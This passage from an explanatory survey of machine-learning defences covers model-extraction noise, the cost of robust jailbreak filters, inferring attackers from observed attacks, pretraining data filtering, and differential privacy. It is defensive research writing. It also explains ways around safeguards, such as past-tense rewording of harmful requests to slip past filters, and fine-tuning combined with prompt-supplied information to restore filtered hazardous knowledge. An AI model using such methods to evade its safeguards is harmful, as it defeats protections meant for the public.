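The noise gives the copier wrong answers to learn from. It also disrupts the generator's training, because the copier has to estimate how a small change in a picture would affect the answer. To do this, it sends two almost identical pictures and divides the difference in its loss by the size of the change. If the change is 0.001 and the noise alters the difference by 0.01, the estimate is wrong by 10.

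The table shows the accuracy of copies without and with MeCo. The last column shows the effect on the owner's model.

| Target | Copy's architecture | Soft labels | Hard labels | Owner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 75.2% → 46.5% | 79.3% → 71.2% | 94.9% → 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 73.9% → 61.4% | 68.9% → 62.3% | 94.9% → 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 58.7% → 29.6% | 72.6% → 59.3% | 76.7% → 75.4% |

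The distributionally robust training mainly helps customers. Wang and colleagues report that it improved the accuracy of the owner's model by 5.3% to 5.6% compared with adding noise without it. MeCo also answered queries 17 to 172 times faster than gradient redirection and a similar defence, which have to solve an optimisation problem for each query.

However, Wang and colleagues found that MeCo weakens as the copier's queries become more like the training pictures, because the noise then has less effect. The defender doesn't have to guess what the copier's queries look like, but MeCo, like Adaptive Misinformation, still relies on them being different from customers' queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes copying with data similar to the target's as the most straightforward approach, so this reliance is a serious gap.

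A copier who knows about the noise could also send each picture several times and average the answers. Sixteen repetitions would cut the random part of the error to a quarter, but the CIFAR-10 attack already uses 20 million queries. Wang and colleagues instead describe a copier who adds noise of their own. This lowered the accuracy of a ResNet18 copy from 51.7% to 25.8%, so a real copier would stop doing it.

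Later defences went back to simulating the copier's queries. *Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction* (Wang, 2024) trains a defence on simulated unusual queries as well as ordinary pictures. MISLEADER also simulates queries and did better than MeCo in the tests they share.

### Why preparing for more attackers costs usefulness

Adding attackers to the set can't make the strongest one weaker, so a defender who wants the same guarantee against a larger set usually has to give up more usefulness.

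Imagine a filter that gives each prompt a danger score. Blocking prompts that score above 0.8 stops 95% of plainly worded harmful requests and also blocks 1% of harmless prompts. Harmful requests in the past tense get lower scores because they look more like history questions. To stop 95% of them, the filter has to block everything above 0.5, which includes 8% of harmless prompts. More customers with history questions then get blocked, even if no attacker ever uses the past tense.

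WARDEN had a similar problem in one test. A version for Llama-3-8B reduced the attack success rate to zero but lowered the model's score on 40 simple, harmless requests to 65%. Another version reduced the attack success rate only from 6.25% to 4.5% but left the model about as useful as before.

Kuhn and colleagues note that preparing for the worst possible outcome can be too conservative in practice, and that some sets include implausible distributions that the available data could rule out. An adjustable radius lets the defender choose a compromise, but the shadow data can't show which radius would include the real attacker. The set also grows quickly if attackers cooperate, since five types of attack make ten possible pairs. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how one attacker's attack can strengthen another's.

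### Learning from attacks after deployment

A company that hosts a model can study the attacks it receives. In March 2026, Choi, Alfeld and Ma published *Identifying Adversary Characteristics from an Observed Attack*, which they later revised under the title *SHERLOC* (2026). The paper considers an attacker that alters inputs to change a model's predictions. It describes the attacker by its knowledge (what it believes the model to be), its capability (which changes it can make) and its objective (which predictions it wants to change).

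The defender starts with a general formula for the attacker's behaviour and searches for values of $K$, $C$ and $O$, the knowledge, capability and objective, that reproduce the observed attacks:

$$\min_{K,C,O}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\lVert \alpha_i-\alpha^*(x_i;K,C,O)\big\rVert.$$

Here $x_i$ is an original input, $\alpha_i$ is the change the attacker made to it, and $\alpha^*$ is the best change for an attacker with those characteristics. The defender must know both the original and the altered inputs, and a company may not know both.

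Choi and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a defender can't uniquely determine an attacker's beliefs about the model and how hard they find each change from the attacks alone. For example, a loan applicant might exaggerate their income by twice as much as their savings. They would do this if they believed income mattered twice as much to the model and found both equally easy to falsify, or if they believed both mattered equally but found savings twice as hard to falsify. More observations don't help, because an attacker's best change to a linear model's input is the same whatever the original input.

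With quadratic models, the best change depends on the input, so different attacks provide different evidence. In simulations, the method recovered the attacker's capability and objective almost perfectly. It recovered only about half of the attacker's knowledge in a test with 12 input features, and observing 5,000 attacks instead of 100 barely helped.

A defender can still benefit from a wrong inference about the attacker. Choi and colleagues measured how much models improved when trained against the inferred attacker, as a percentage of the improvement from training against the true one. On handwritten digits, a linear model got 95% to 97%, although the method had learned almost nothing about the attacker's true knowledge. When the method inferred the attacker's objective for a quadratic model, the figure was 72% to 105%. A control that had the same background information but saw no attacks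 got only 15% to 20%, so most of the benefit came from observing attacks.

Even training against the true attacker, though, raised the average probability of the correct class by only 0.02 to 0.065 in the reported classification tests. The experiments also use much simpler models than most work in this field, and they don't cover copying. Observations might help against copying too, since gradient redirection worked best with a proxy trained on the copier's actual queries. A defender would still be assuming that future attackers resemble past ones, and an attacker might send misleading queries first.

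This approach suits a hosted model because the company sees the inputs and can replace the model. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights does so in private, and the publisher can't update their copy. A publisher can learn from altered models that people post online, such as the one trained on Hollie Mengert's illustrations, but can use this only to protect its next release.

### Removing knowledge before training

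A publisher can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford filtered out text about biology that could help someone build a weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They did not simulate any attacks during training.

A separate language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The filter treated a document as suspicious if it contained two or more of these terms, as 8.4% of documents in the main training phase did. The strictest version of the filter removed every suspicious document. A milder version, used in the final phase of training, passed suspicious documents to a small classifier and removed 5.0% of all documents instead of 9.4%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power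 needed to train the model.

The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as the other defences the researchers compared could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal representations of harmful text. Filtering probably holds up better because defences applied after training tend to hide knowledge that a little fine-tuning can recover, while an attacker has to teach a filtered model from the beginning. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

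Filtering still needs shadow data, because the developer has to describe what to remove. In this experiment the key terms came from the same 24,453 documents that the test attacker later used for fine-tuning. This gave the filter an unusually good description of the attacker's subject, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker interested in a neighbouring subject that the terms don't cover. But the developer only has to recognise the subject, without guessing the attacker's optimiser or learning rate.

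The protection also has limits that better filtering wouldn't remove. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. Filtering also seems to work poorly against behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as writing insults or agreeing to harmful requests. Adding deliberately false biology to the training text gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.

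Ten thousand steps isn't a large attack either. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the researchers acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost little. They think good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, since the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they used cost over \$200,000 to create. A publisher that already has a trained model would also have to train a new one from scratch.

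### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's data

Differential privacy gives a guarantee of the same form as certified unlearning, but it compares training on two datasets. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $B$ of possible models,

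$$\Pr[\mathcal{T}(D)\in B]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{T}(D')\in B]+\delta.$$

This inequality doesn't depend on who the attacker is, so the defender needs no shadow data. The inequality holds even if the attacker has the model's weights, knows every other record and has unlimited computing power, because no calculation on the finished model can reveal more about the record than the model contains.

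The inequality also limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly flags a share $f$ of non-members, it can correctly flag at most $e^{\varepsilon}f+\delta$ of members. With $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=0.00001$ and $f=0.1\%$, the attack can correctly flag at most 0.27% of members. With $\varepsilon=8$ and the same $\delta$ and $f$, the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer limits the attack at that false positive rate.

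The usual way to train such a model is to cap the size of each record's gradient and add random noise to every update. This hides the influence of individual records but also makes real patterns harder to learn, so accuracy falls, and it falls further with less data. When publishing the average of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, noise with a typical size of $1/(n\varepsilon)$ is enough. With $\varepsilon=1$, that is 0.0001 for 10,000 people but 0.01 for 100. Training a neural network requires noise in every weight over thousands of updates, which reduces accuracy far more than adding noise to one average. Accuracy tends to fall most for small groups, because the model has few examples of them.

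The guarantee also weakens when one person contributes many records. For 32 pictures by the same artist, $\varepsilon$ is effectively 32 times as large, so a guarantee for single pictures gives the artist's style almost no protection. As Yang and colleagues pointed out, the guarantee doesn't hide facts about the whole dataset, such as a bank's default rate. It doesn't prevent someone from copying the model either. In *Marich* (2023), copies of differentially private models were only about 2.3% to 7.4% less accurate than copies of ordinary ones.

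### Choosing by situation

The best approach depends mostly on whether the defender controls the training and can change anything afterwards.

| Situation | Most promising approach | Remaining assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Simulate several attackers, then update the defence from observed attacks | Later attackers resemble earlier ones | Some early attacks succeed, and the company has to keep monitoring and retraining |
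| Released weights, dangerous knowledge | Filter the pretraining data | The filter covers everything dangerous | Training from scratch and losing some harmless text |
| Released weights, harmful behaviour | Simulate varied fine-tuning attacks | A real attack resembles one of them | More computing and possibly a less useful model |
| Private training data | Differential privacy | Each person contributes few records, and the secret concerns individuals | Lower accuracy, especially with little data |
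| Published data | Simulate many models and training methods | Future methods resemble current ones | More computing and possibly more visible changes |

A defender may need more than one of these. A bank that hosts a model could use differential privacy to protect individual customers, a defence like D-S²HARE to hide its default rate, and monitoring to detect copying. If it sold the weights instead, the first two protections would still apply, but it could no longer monitor how buyers used the model.

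People who publish their own pictures or writing have the fewest options. They can't make a stranger train a model with differential privacy. They could add enough noise to make each picture differentially private by itself, but that much noise would hide almost everything that distinguishes one picture from another, so the pictures would no longer be worth publishing.
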